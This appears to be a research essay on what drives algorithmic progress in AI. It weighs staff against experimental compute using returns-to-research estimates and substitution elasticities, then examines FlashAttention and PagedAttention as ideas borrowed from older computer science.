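Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of two- to threefold growth a year at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024, and another with the same range for leading laboratories from 2023 to 2025. A company of 500 people would grow to 4,000 in three years at the lower rate and to 13,500 at the higher rate.

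Cunningham and colleagues use the upper end of this range to estimate the returns to research. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, the returns equal that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency to have tripled each year, a rounded figure from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' study of language models up to 2023.

For research effort they average the growth of its ingredients, weighting each by its share of spending. The ingredients are staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI assistants. Staff and chips both roughly tripled each year, and the third ingredient was small at the time. Research effort therefore tripled too, and the returns are

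$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

The logarithms turn yearly multiples into continuous growth rates. Since staff and chips grew at about the same pace, the calculation doesn't need their shares of spending, which nobody outside the companies knows. For the same reason, we can't tell from the result whether staff or chips contributed more to the gains.

Both figures of three are uncertain. Published rates of efficiency growth range from about 1.6× a year, for arithmetic alone in small models, to Ho's best guess of 10× for leading systems on benchmarks.

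| Efficiency growth per year | Returns if research effort doubles each year | Returns if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 |

At the lowest value in the table, doubling research effort eventually raises efficiency by about a third. At the highest, it raises it tenfold. An estimate of 1 is a sensible middle value, and it agrees with the central figures for image recognition and linear programming better than one might expect from such different data. But it rests on the assumption that growth has been steady, and research effort may have accelerated recently. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate based on data up to 2024 may not apply to a company that works like this.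 (Whether such use has made progress faster, or even self-sustaining, is a separate matter.)

Staff are also only one part of the research effort in this calculation. If staff account for a third of a company's effort and the company doubles only its staff, effort rises by a factor of 1.26. With returns of 1, efficiency rises by the same factor. With Douglas and Verstyuk's share of 80%, efficiency would rise by a factor of 1.74.

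### Why headcount is a poor measure

Headcount figures for AI companies include salespeople, lawyers and customer support staff as well as researchers. Suppose a company grows in one year from 500 people, 300 of them researchers, to 1,500 people, 600 of them researchers. Its headcount has tripled, but its number of researchers has only doubled. If efficiency tripled in the same year, the estimated returns are 1 using headcount and 1.6 using the number of researchers. Companies that have recently started selling a popular product probably hire faster outside research than within it, so estimates based on headcount may well understate the returns.

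It is also unclear which researchers to count. In computer chess, for example, Erdil and colleagues say one could count only the people who work on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. They point out that a narrow count often grows much faster in a new field because it starts from a smaller number. Eth and Davidson estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of research on AI software, but that most of them don't work on the most capable systems.

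If a leading company triples its research staff from 1,000 to 3,000 by recruiting from universities and smaller firms, the world has no more AI researchers than before. The recruits may get more done with better tools and more chips, but the field loses what they would have produced in their old jobs. The company's growth would then overstate how much the search for improvements had expanded. The low-hanging fruit claim is about the whole field, where the number of people who could do this work grows much more slowly than OpenAI's staff.

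Ideas also spread between organisations, as they did in the speedrun, so a company that hired nobody for a year would still improve by copying what others published. An estimate that credits all of a company's progress to its own staff therefore overstates how productive each of them is.

Finally, counting researchers weights them all equally. Erdil and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu (2023) arguing that the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. If a company hires the best candidates first, tripling its headcount less than triples its research effort. An estimate of λ based on headcount then combines the effects of duplicated work and less productive recruits. Better coordination could reduce duplication, but getting more productive recruits would require better training or a larger pool of talented people.

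### Numbers or rare skill?

Some people who work in AI describe a shortage of ideas rather than staff. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that the field had more companies than ideas. In his view, the success of ever-larger training runs had led everybody to do the same thing.

In the Jones model, this describes a low λ. If ten companies each have a thousand people working on the same approach and keep their results secret, many of them will make the same discoveries separately. Giving each company another thousand people would add less than sending a few hundred to work on something different. Sutskever has a reason to hold this view, because his company depends on the belief that a small team with different ideas can compete. Still, the view fits the record of training gains, in which a few large changes,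 above all the Transformer, did more than the small improvements combined.

A shortage of ideas could also be a reason to hire, since more attempts make another discovery like the Transformer more likely. But hiring only helps in this way if the added researchers explore independently, and a company under pressure to release its next model may prefer to have them work on the approach it already knows.

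Pay is evidence of which kind of researcher companies find scarce. Douglas and Verstyuk report that real wages in computing occupations have kept a roughly constant lead over average wages since 1970. If computing staff in general had become steadily scarcer, we would expect that lead to have widened. Pay looks very different at the top of the profession. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. This is a competitor's account, but even a tenth of that sum would pay many ordinary researchers for a year. A company that makes such an offer evidently doesn't believe that a large group of average recruits could do the same work.

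High pay for a few people doesn't prove that only they can find improvements, however. Someone who moves from a rival also brings knowledge of what the rival has tried, which can save the new employer months of work but adds nothing to what the field as a whole knows. In that case, the high pay is for spreading old discoveries, and training more researchers wouldn't help because they wouldn't have the rival's knowledge.

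Experience may also take longer to acquire as a field matures. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones showing that inventors in general have become older at their first patent and work in larger teams, because they must learn more before they can add anything new. Newcomers to AI can still contribute at small scale, as the Yale students who set a speedrun record in 2026 did. But improving a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips takes experience that few people can get outside the companies that own such clusters.

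The size of those clusters also helps explain the pay. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power for research, a researcher who saves 1% of that by choosing better experiments is worth $100 million a year. The same person would be worth far less to a university with a hundred chips. A very high salary can therefore reflect the expense of experiments as much as the rarity of talent.

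## Is computing power for experiments the scarcer input?

AI companies bought chips for experiments at the same time as they hired people, so the past decade's gains could have come mostly from either (economists call this an identification problem).

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, roughly estimated that algorithmic efficiency in language models was growing by 3–4× a year and hardware by about 4×. Staff had roughly tripled each year, but he counted this as a doubling because he thought the average recruit was becoming less productive. He then raised the doubling to the power of 0.7 to allow for duplicated work, which leaves useful labour growing by 1.6× a year.

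The growth rates fit equally well whether hardware alone or labour alone produced the gains. If hardware did, the new researchers added nothing. If labour did, efficiency doubled about 2.7 times for each doubling of useful labour, and hiring more researchers is extremely effective.

To divide the credit, Greenblatt guessed what would happen if a company lost most of its chips. He thought that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. That gives compute an exponent of 0.4, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, labour's exponent must be 0.6:

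$$\text{research effort} = K^{0.4} L^{0.6}$$

Here *K* is experimental compute and *L* is useful labour. Effort then grew by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3× a year. If efficiency grew 3.5× a year, the returns to research are ln 3.5 / ln 2.3, or 1.5. (Greenblatt's own version of this calculation contained an error, which a commenter corrected.)

The answer depends a lot on compute's exponent. If researchers would work 3 times slower rather than 2.5 times, the exponent is 0.48. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put it at about two-thirds, which is compute's share of AI companies' research spending.

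| Exponent on compute | Returns to research | Eventual efficiency gain from doubling staff only | Eventual efficiency gain from doubling compute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 1.55× | 1.51× |
| 0.48 | 1.4 | 1.42× | 1.58× |
| 0.67 | 1.2 | 1.21× | 1.71× |

Greenblatt's guess implies that doubling the staff is worth about as much as doubling the chips, while Ho and Whitfill's estimate implies that doubling the chips is worth far more. All three rows of the table are consistent with the same history.

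Compute could also have driven most of the past growth without being the more valuable input at the margin. In the top row, labour has the larger exponent, but compute accounts for two-thirds of the growth in research effort because it grew 4× a year, while useful labour grew only 1.6×.

### Can people stand in for chips?

The exponents in this formula stay the same whatever the ratio of people to chips. With Greenblatt's values, a millionfold increase in labour would make research about 4,000 times faster on the same chips. That is hard to believe if most ideas need an experiment and the chips are already in use.

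Economists use a more general formula, in which the elasticity of substitution is constant but can take different values. This elasticity, written σ, measures how readily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that spends its money well raises its compute per employee by σ%. The formula is

$$R = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

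where *R* is the speed of research and α is the weight on compute. When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula reduces to the simpler one with fixed exponents. When ρ is above 0, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When ρ is below 0, they are complements, and a fixed supply of either sets a ceiling on the speed of research.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson works through the case of ρ = −0.2 with equal weights. Set today's compute and labour both to 1 and let labour grow without limit. *L*^(−0.2) then shrinks towards zero, which leaves

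$$R_{\max} = (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0)^{1/(-0.2)} = 0.5^{-5} = 32$$

No number of researchers, however brilliant, could then make progress more than 32 times faster than it is today without more chips. The approach to that ceiling is slow:

| Labour, with compute fixed | Speed at ρ = −0.4 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.38× | 1.40× | 1.41× |
| 10× | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
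| 1,000× | 4.9× | 10× | 32× |
| 1,000,000× | 5.6× | 24× | 1,000× |
| Unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | Unlimited |

The value of ρ greatly affects what a million AI researchers could do, which is Davidson's question, but it hardly matters for ordinary hiring. A company that doubles its staff gets about 1.4 times the speed in every column, and that result depends much more on the weights than on ρ.

Davidson says estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2× and 100×. Researchers at Epoch AI have pointed to a σ of 0.7 in American manufacturing, or a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, and they mostly measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, companies can reorganise their work around whichever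 input is plentiful. He thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, though he calls his post a rough research note.

The formula treats the two inputs alike, so at ρ = −0.2 extra chips without extra people couldn't have made research more than 32 times faster either. A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, and labour by only three or four. If the formula were right, more chips should by now be nearly worthless to the companies, yet they keep buying them. Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple formula, but thought it was weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, since that number has changed much less than raw compute.

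### Four companies and two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI companies directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research.

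Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages. A company would double its compute per employee if σ is 1, leaving the split of its budget unchanged, and would more than double it if σ is above 1. In the data, compute became much cheaper, and companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, compute and employees would be strong substitutes, and halving the relative price of compute would lead a company to use six times as much per employee.

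Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. These experiments get more expensive even as raw compute gets cheaper. If the price of a FLOP falls by 30% a year while the largest training runs grow fourfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size costs 2.8 times as much as it did the year before. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of shifting their spending to researchers, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers would not help without more large experiments.

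| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different way of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every variation. But when compute is priced differently, the raw-compute estimate drops to 0.89, just under 1, which would make compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes.

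A bigger problem is that they had no data on research compute. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this implies the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. The assumption also puts the same estimate of training compute on both sides of the frontier-experiment equation, which makes a close fit almost inevitable. The σ of roughly zero then shows little more than that headcount didn't vary with relative prices after controlling for training compute.

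The ratio of research compute to training compute changes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, even though its spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Nobody has produced a much better estimate since. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues said that one of the biggest unknowns was how research spending is split between people, data, experiments and running AI assistants, and they asked AI companies to publish the split. A month later, Tadepalli left experimental compute out of the model and called it a matter for future research.

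### Where the compute goes

AI companies spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and nearly $2 billion on running models for users. The final training runs of the models it released cost only about $500 million. These figures come partly from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the rest of the year.

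In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether this was unique to OpenAI by looking at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had just published their accounts to sell shares. Final training runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and would be about 12% if that family of video models were excluded.

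Some of the remaining 77–90% goes to generating training data and to models the company never releases, rather than to experiments. Experiments also waste more chip time than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's other work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the arithmetic instead of 9.6%.

Still, a company must think experiments are valuable if it spends several times as much on working out what to train as on the training itself. Experiments also cost more than the people who design them. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. Anthropic's 2025 figures are $4.1 billion for compute to develop models and $2.9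 billion for staff and all other non-compute expenses. Compute therefore made up over 70% of combined spending on compute and staff at MiniMax and Z.ai, and at least 59% at Anthropic, roughly in line with Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds.

Spending shares equal exponents only if companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price, which is doubtful for researchers. A company that hires one star for $10 million may have to raise the pay of its existing researchers, so it may stop hiring even when another researcher would be worth far more than their salary. A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output by 50%, while doubling its chips would raise it by only 18%, even though Anthropic spends more on chips. If so, spending shares greatly overstate how much chips matter.

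Compute budgets are also growing very fast, so chips are less likely to stay as scarce relative to people as they are now. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. But these totals include spending on chips that serve users, and the largest training runs keep growing, so the number of large experiments a company can run may rise much more slowly.

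### What researchers expect

Another way around the identification problem is to ask researchers what they would do with more help. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. Labour would therefore rise 900-fold, while chips for experiments would keep increasing only at the usual rate.

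Most of the five said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said compute was already the bottleneck, with a backlog of jobs. Forethought summarises their estimates as progress 2 to 20 times faster, a tiny gain from 900 times the labour. With equal weights, the formula gives 10× for ρ = −0.2 and 30× for ρ = 0. The 30× figure is more than any of the five expected over a period of years.

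The individual answers varied widely. One researcher thought ten years of progress would take four or five years, while another thought 60 years of progress would take three years. They also disagreed about whether the boost would last. One expected the next three years of progress to happen ten times faster but the next ten years only about three times faster, as we would expect if the easy gains ran out. Another expected a 3× speedup over three years and a 5–10× speedup over ten.

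Much of the disagreement was about how far good judgement can make up for a shortage of chips. The interviewers asked how much faster a project's experiments would go if researchers ran them at smaller scale wherever possible, and the answers ranged from a 5% speedup to 10×. The answers for eliminating every bug ranged from 5% to 5×.

The five interviewees came from the interviewers' own professional networks, so they aren't a representative sample, and Forethought thinks they represent researchers who expect fast progress. They also spoke before AI agents wrote much of the code at these companies. Several said that small experiments took longer to code than to run. Faster coding would let researchers run many more of these experiments, until chips ran short for them too.

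### Do important gains appear only at large scale?

A shortage of chips needn't hold researchers back much if they can discover an improvement on a small model, but few people can look for one that works only on a huge model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past gains grew with scale, but we can't infer from this whether those gains were visible in small experiments.

Josephson and his colleagues argue in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the most important improvements were compute-dependent, meaning that they help only large models. Compute-independent improvements already help small ones. They tested several improvements of both kinds on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent improvements together gave a training gain of about 3.5×. One of the three was FlashAttention, so the figure presumably counts chip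 time as well as FLOP. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that a model needs for long texts, gave no training gain at that size. Its inventors tested it mainly on small models in 2019, and its value became clear only as models grew.

Josephson puts the gain from the Transformer at 10–50× at large scale and suggests that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. But his team tested only one model size, which can't show how a gain changes with scale. The team classified improvements as compute-dependent partly on the basis of earlier papers and of which improvements developers had used in large models.

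The Transformer is a poor example of an improvement that small experiments would miss. Forethought cites measurements by Gundlach and colleagues in which it beat the LSTM by about 6× at 10^15 FLOP and 28× at 10^17. A modern chip running at 40% utilisation performs 10^17 FLOP in about four minutes. The hard part was finding the design, since a researcher with one such chip could have seen the advantage, and seen it grow with compute, by training a few models of different sizes.

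Other improvements do seem to need a capable model. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Teaching a model to reason by rewarding correct answers also needs a capable model, because one that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. A university team testing this method on a small model in 2019 might reasonably have given up on it.

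Forethought points out that more compute can also make discoveries easier. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have beaten an LSTM a hundredfold, a gain too large to miss. In that case, extra chips partly replace skill, because researchers need less judgement to recognise a large gain than a small one.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test case because American export controls limited the company's access to advanced chips. Josephson reports that the model's final training run took 2.788 million GPU hours on NVIDIA's H800, a restricted version of the H100. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s, 11 times as many. DeepSeek made up much of the difference with better methods, including a mixture-of-experts design, attention that needs less memory, and lower-precision training.

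Josephson takes this as evidence for his own view, because the methods that helped most work best at scale, though it could also suggest that talented researchers can replace chips. Even this economical run was far more than most research groups could afford. It would have used 2,000 chips for 58 days and, at $2 per chip per hour, cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's research and development spending as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole effort would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

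DeepSeek also benefited from other companies' discoveries, and building on a discovery takes fewer resources than making it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully make up for the gap with better ideas. It notes that OpenAI and Google, which have far more chips, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. DeepSeek has made important inventions of its own, but fewer.

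This comparison has the same identification problem, because the companies with the most chips also pay the most. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers' salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The leaders may therefore have made more discoveries because they had more compute, because they hired better people, or because good people prefer to work where the chips are. DeepSeek shows that a skilled team can save a great deal of compute in a training run, but not what the same team would have found with ten times as many chips for experiments.

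### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Davidson's main reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers need experiments, and each experiment can come to need less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Algorithmic progress therefore increases both inputs.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are useful. A company that halves the compute needed to train a given model usually uses the saving to train a more capable one, so its largest runs take as much compute as before, and so do experiments at 1% of their size. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of such experiments must have fallen, yet progress didn't slow down.

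Josephson accepts the point but thinks it leaves out how much a "small" experiment has grown. At a leading company, one may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many gains that independent researchers couldn't see. Each leading company may also be running at least as many large experiments as before. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly nine times as much on other research and development compute as on its final runs. If all of that had gone to experiments that each cost 1% as much as the final runs, it would have paid for more than 900.

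Davidson also expects better researchers to learn more from each experiment, by choosing more informative ones and stopping failing ones early. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. If that guess is roughly right, it supports hiring better people more than hiring a larger number of them.

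Finally, he replies that some improvements need hardly any compute. These include changes to prompts and the software around a model, as well as most speedups for existing models, because an engineer can time a new kernel on one chip within minutes. Small training experiments are also cheap. At $3 per chip-hour, an 81-second attempt at the NanoGPT record costs about 54 cents. A test at 1% of the size of DeepSeek-V3's final run would cost about $84,000.

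That difference matters more for the low-hanging fruit claim than any single value of σ. Researchers looking for faster kernels or tricks for small models will usually run out of ideas or working hours before they run out of chips, so more people should find more gains. But testing a new architecture for the next leading model may mean waiting weeks for chips, and adding a researcher would mostly lengthen the queue. If most of the remaining gains require large experiments like these, experimental compute limits progress more than the number of researchers does, even though many people could still find useful savings elsewhere.

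### Experiments on the researchers themselves

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of the historical record won't settle the question, and propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much they improve a model. Random assignment would ensure that the teams with more compute weren't also systematically more talented. Another would take methods that work in small training runs and test them in a series of larger ones. If most still worked, companies could do more of their search for improvements on small models. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

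The budget experiment could check Greenblatt's guess directly. If teams with a tenth of the compute progressed 2.5 times more slowly, compute's exponent would be about 0.4. Measuring σ would require varying the number of researchers as well, so that some teams have twice the staff, some have ten times the compute, and some have both. With equal weights and ρ = 0, doubling the staff raises a team's speed by 41% whatever its compute budget. With ρ = −0.2, the same doubling raises speed by 40% on the ordinary budget and 51% on the larger one.

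Teams differ so much in skill and luck that the trial would need a great many of them to detect a gap of about ten percentage points. It would also have to last long enough for the teams to adapt to their budgets. Ho and Whitfill note that testing whether a method works at the scale of the leading models takes as much compute as training one of those models, which only a few companies have.

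## Does the computer science literature hold unused speedups, and can AI find them?

Because new kernels take so little effort to test, a speedup already described in another field is about the easiest kind of idea to try. AI researchers have borrowed several. Muon's core calculation dates from 1933, and speculative decoding resembles the way processors guess the next instructions and start on them early. The two best-documented cases are FlashAttention and PagedAttention, because their papers name the older research they drew on.

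### FlashAttention

Attention is the step in which a Transformer compares tokens with one another. For a text of *N* tokens, the chip computes a score for every pair, which makes an *N*-by-*N* table. It turns each row into weights that add up to 1 (an operation called softmax) and uses them to mix information from the tokens. At 1,024 tokens the table holds about a million scores, and a model computes many such tables in every layer.

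A chip has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory next to its arithmetic units. On NVIDIA's A100, the main memory holds 40 or 80 gigabytes and moves up to 2 terabytes per second. The fast memory moves around 19 terabytes per second, but each of the chip's 108 processing units has only 192 kilobytes of it. Standard programs wrote the whole table of scores to main memory, read it back to apply softmax, wrote out the result, and read that back to do the mixing.

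Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, split the work into blocks that fit in the fast memory, so the full table never goes to main memory at all. Programmers call this tiling. Softmax gets in the way, because it divides each number in a row by a sum over the entire row, which seems to require having the entire row at hand. The way round this is to keep two running figures for each row: the largest score so far, *m*, and the sum ℓ of *e*^(score − *m*). Two blocks then combine as follows:

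$$m = \max(m_1, m_2), \qquad \ell = e^{m_1 - m}\,\ell_1 + e^{m_2 - m}\,\ell_2$$

Suppose a row contains the scores 1, 3, 2 and 5, and the chip handles them two at a time. The first pair gives *m* = 3 and ℓ = 1.135, and the second gives *m* = 5 and ℓ = 1.050. Combining them gives 0.135 × 1.135 + 1.050 = 1.203, the same value the chip would get by processing all four scores at once. The chip rescales the mixed output in the same way.

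During training, the chip needs the scores a second time to work out how to adjust the parameters. FlashAttention computes them again instead of storing them, so it does more arithmetic than the standard method and is still much faster. Dao and colleagues measured both on a medium-sized GPT-2:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
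| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

At the A100's bandwidth, moving 40.3 gigabytes takes 20–27 milliseconds, or roughly half to two thirds of the standard method's running time.

Dao and colleagues connect their approach most directly to a 1988 analysis of how much data a sorting program must move between slow and fast memory. They also mention databases, where combining two large tables raises the same difficulty, and a 1968 model of how programs use memory. The main idea was therefore at least 34 years old. But the Transformer only appeared in 2017, so nobody can have overlooked this use of the idea for more than five years.

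Other researchers were also close to finding FlashAttention. *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (Milakov and Gimelshein, 2018) described the running calculation and used it to make softmax alone up to 1.3 times faster. *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021) presented a method that cut the extra memory attention needs by a factor of 59 for a text of 16,384 tokens. The method ran at about the standard speed because it still moved too much data. FlashAttention came out five months later. More researchers might have brought it forward by a year or two, but with several groups working on the same step, somebody would probably have found it soon anyway.

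How much FlashAttention sped up training depended on the software it replaced. A small GPT-2 took 9.5 days to train with the popular Hugging Face library, 4.7 days with NVIDIA's better-tuned Megatron-LM, and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. The gain was only 15% over the program that held the speed record for training BERT, another language model. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives 2–3× as the usual speedup over standard attention code.

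The idea was freely available, but applying it took specialist work. The usual AI programming tools don't let programmers choose which memory holds which numbers, so the team had to write a kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's low-level language. Each variant of attention needed its own kernel, and a kernel for one chip might not suit the next. Together AI (2026), which sells AI computing and has Tri Dao as its chief scientist, reports that FlashAttention-3 came out a year after the chips it was designed for were generally available. *FlashAttention-4* reports that arithmetic speed rose 2.25-fold from the H100 to the B200 while the bandwidth of one kind of fast memory stayed the same, so engineers had to redesign the kernel again.

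### PagedAttention

Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, set out to reduce the memory that key-value caches waste. On an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 gigabytes, and about 12 are available for caches. Each token needs 800 kilobytes of cache, so the chip has room for about 15,700 tokens.

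Most serving programs kept each conversation's cache in one unbroken stretch of memory. Because an answer's length isn't known in advance, they reserved space for the longest one allowed, which was 2,048 tokens for this model. Only seven conversations then fit on the chip, even if each stopped after 300 tokens. In the systems that Kwon and colleagues measured, just 20–38% of the cache memory held actual tokens.

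PagedAttention divides the memory into blocks that each hold 16 tokens, and assigns more blocks to a conversation as it grows. The blocks can be anywhere in memory because a table records where each one is. A 300-token conversation takes 19 blocks and leaves only four token slots unused, so 51 such conversations fit on the chip instead of seven.

Operating systems have long managed memory this way, a method called paging, and Kwon and colleagues cite a 1962 paper by Tom Kilburn and others as the source. They borrowed another method too, in which an operating system lets two programs share a page and copies it only when one of them changes it. PagedAttention shares memory in the same way when a model writes several answers to one prompt. In one test of beam search, where the model keeps several candidate answers going at once, sharing saved 38–55% of the cache memory.

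The team had to adapt the method. An operating system that runs short of memory usually moves out the pages likely to be needed last. A language model reads a conversation's whole cache at every step, so moving out only part of it is useless. vLLM, the program built around PagedAttention, therefore moves out all of a conversation's blocks or none. It can also delete the blocks and compute them again later, which an operating system can't do with a user's data. Existing attention kernels needed the cache to be stored in one continuous stretch of memory, so the team wrote new ones. The whole program came to about 8,500 lines of Python and 2,000 lines of lower-level code.

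vLLM served 2–4 times as many requests as the best earlier systems at the same latency. One of those systems, Orca, wasn't publicly available, so Kwon and colleagues compared vLLM with their own reconstruction of it. Even when one version of the reconstruction was given every answer's length in advance, vLLM handled 1.7–2.7 times as many requests in a test on long conversations. The advantage was smaller for a 175-billion-parameter model with short conversations, because that set-up had plenty of spare memory.

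Paging also made the attention kernel 20–26% slower because the kernel had to look up the blocks, though larger batches sped up the whole system by far more than that. Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found in *vAttention* that vLLM's kernel was up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2, and that FlashAttention-3 didn't support paging when it came out. The two borrowed ideas interfered with each other, so programmers had to rewrite attention kernels to use both.

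Few people served language models large enough to have this problem before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so the opportunity went unnoticed for about three years, even though PagedAttention came 61 years after Kilburn's paper. In both cases, the opportunity went unnoticed for far less time than the idea had existed.

Both teams also included people who already knew the older field. Christopher Ré, who worked on FlashAttention, was already known for database research, and Ion Stoica, who worked on PagedAttention, is known for large-scale computing systems. This fits the low-hanging fruit claim in one respect, because people who know two fields well are much rarer than people who know one. An AI model trained on both literatures might be able to do the same job.

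### How many more are there?

The best argument that many unused speedups remain comes from medicine. The information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of articles showed fish oil changes the blood in certain ways, while another suggested that similar changes might help people with Raynaud's disease, which reduces circulation in the fingers in the cold. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987), he compared 25 articles from the first group with 34 from the second and found no citations connecting them. Nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment, although anyone who read both groups could have worked it out.

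Swanson later reported that a controlled trial with 32 patients supported the idea. He also found other links, including one between magnesium and migraine, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) calls two bodies of work complementary if together they reveal something that neither reveals alone. By this definition, research on operating systems and research on serving language models were complementary until 2023.

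Swanson's cases show that such links exist, but not how many there are. People publish the links that work and seldom mention the many that fail. The same selection bias affects the two attention methods, which are famous because they worked.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), the survey behind Eth and Davidson's rough estimate for algorithms in general, provides a broader count. It uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. About half the families had hardly improved, but 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone had replaced a method too slow for large inputs with a practical one.

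Discovery has slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families. Sherry and Thompson aren't sure why. Some algorithms had already reached a mathematical limit, the easier improvements may have run out, and researchers may have moved on to approximate methods.

Algorithms also improved much more for larger problems. The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. For finding the closest match in a collection, the total improvement was 15× with a hundred items and about 4 million× with a hundred million. Many steps inside a language model work on only thousands or tens of thousands of items at a time, so they gain much less from better algorithms of this kind.

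The survey counts only reductions in the number of operations, so it leaves out methods that save memory or spread the same work over more processors, the kind of idea that has helped AI most. FlashAttention, which does 13% more arithmetic than the method it replaced, would count as no progress. The survey also excludes approximate methods, although AI models can often tolerate small errors. It therefore gives little evidence of how many useful ideas remain in research on memory and parallel computing.

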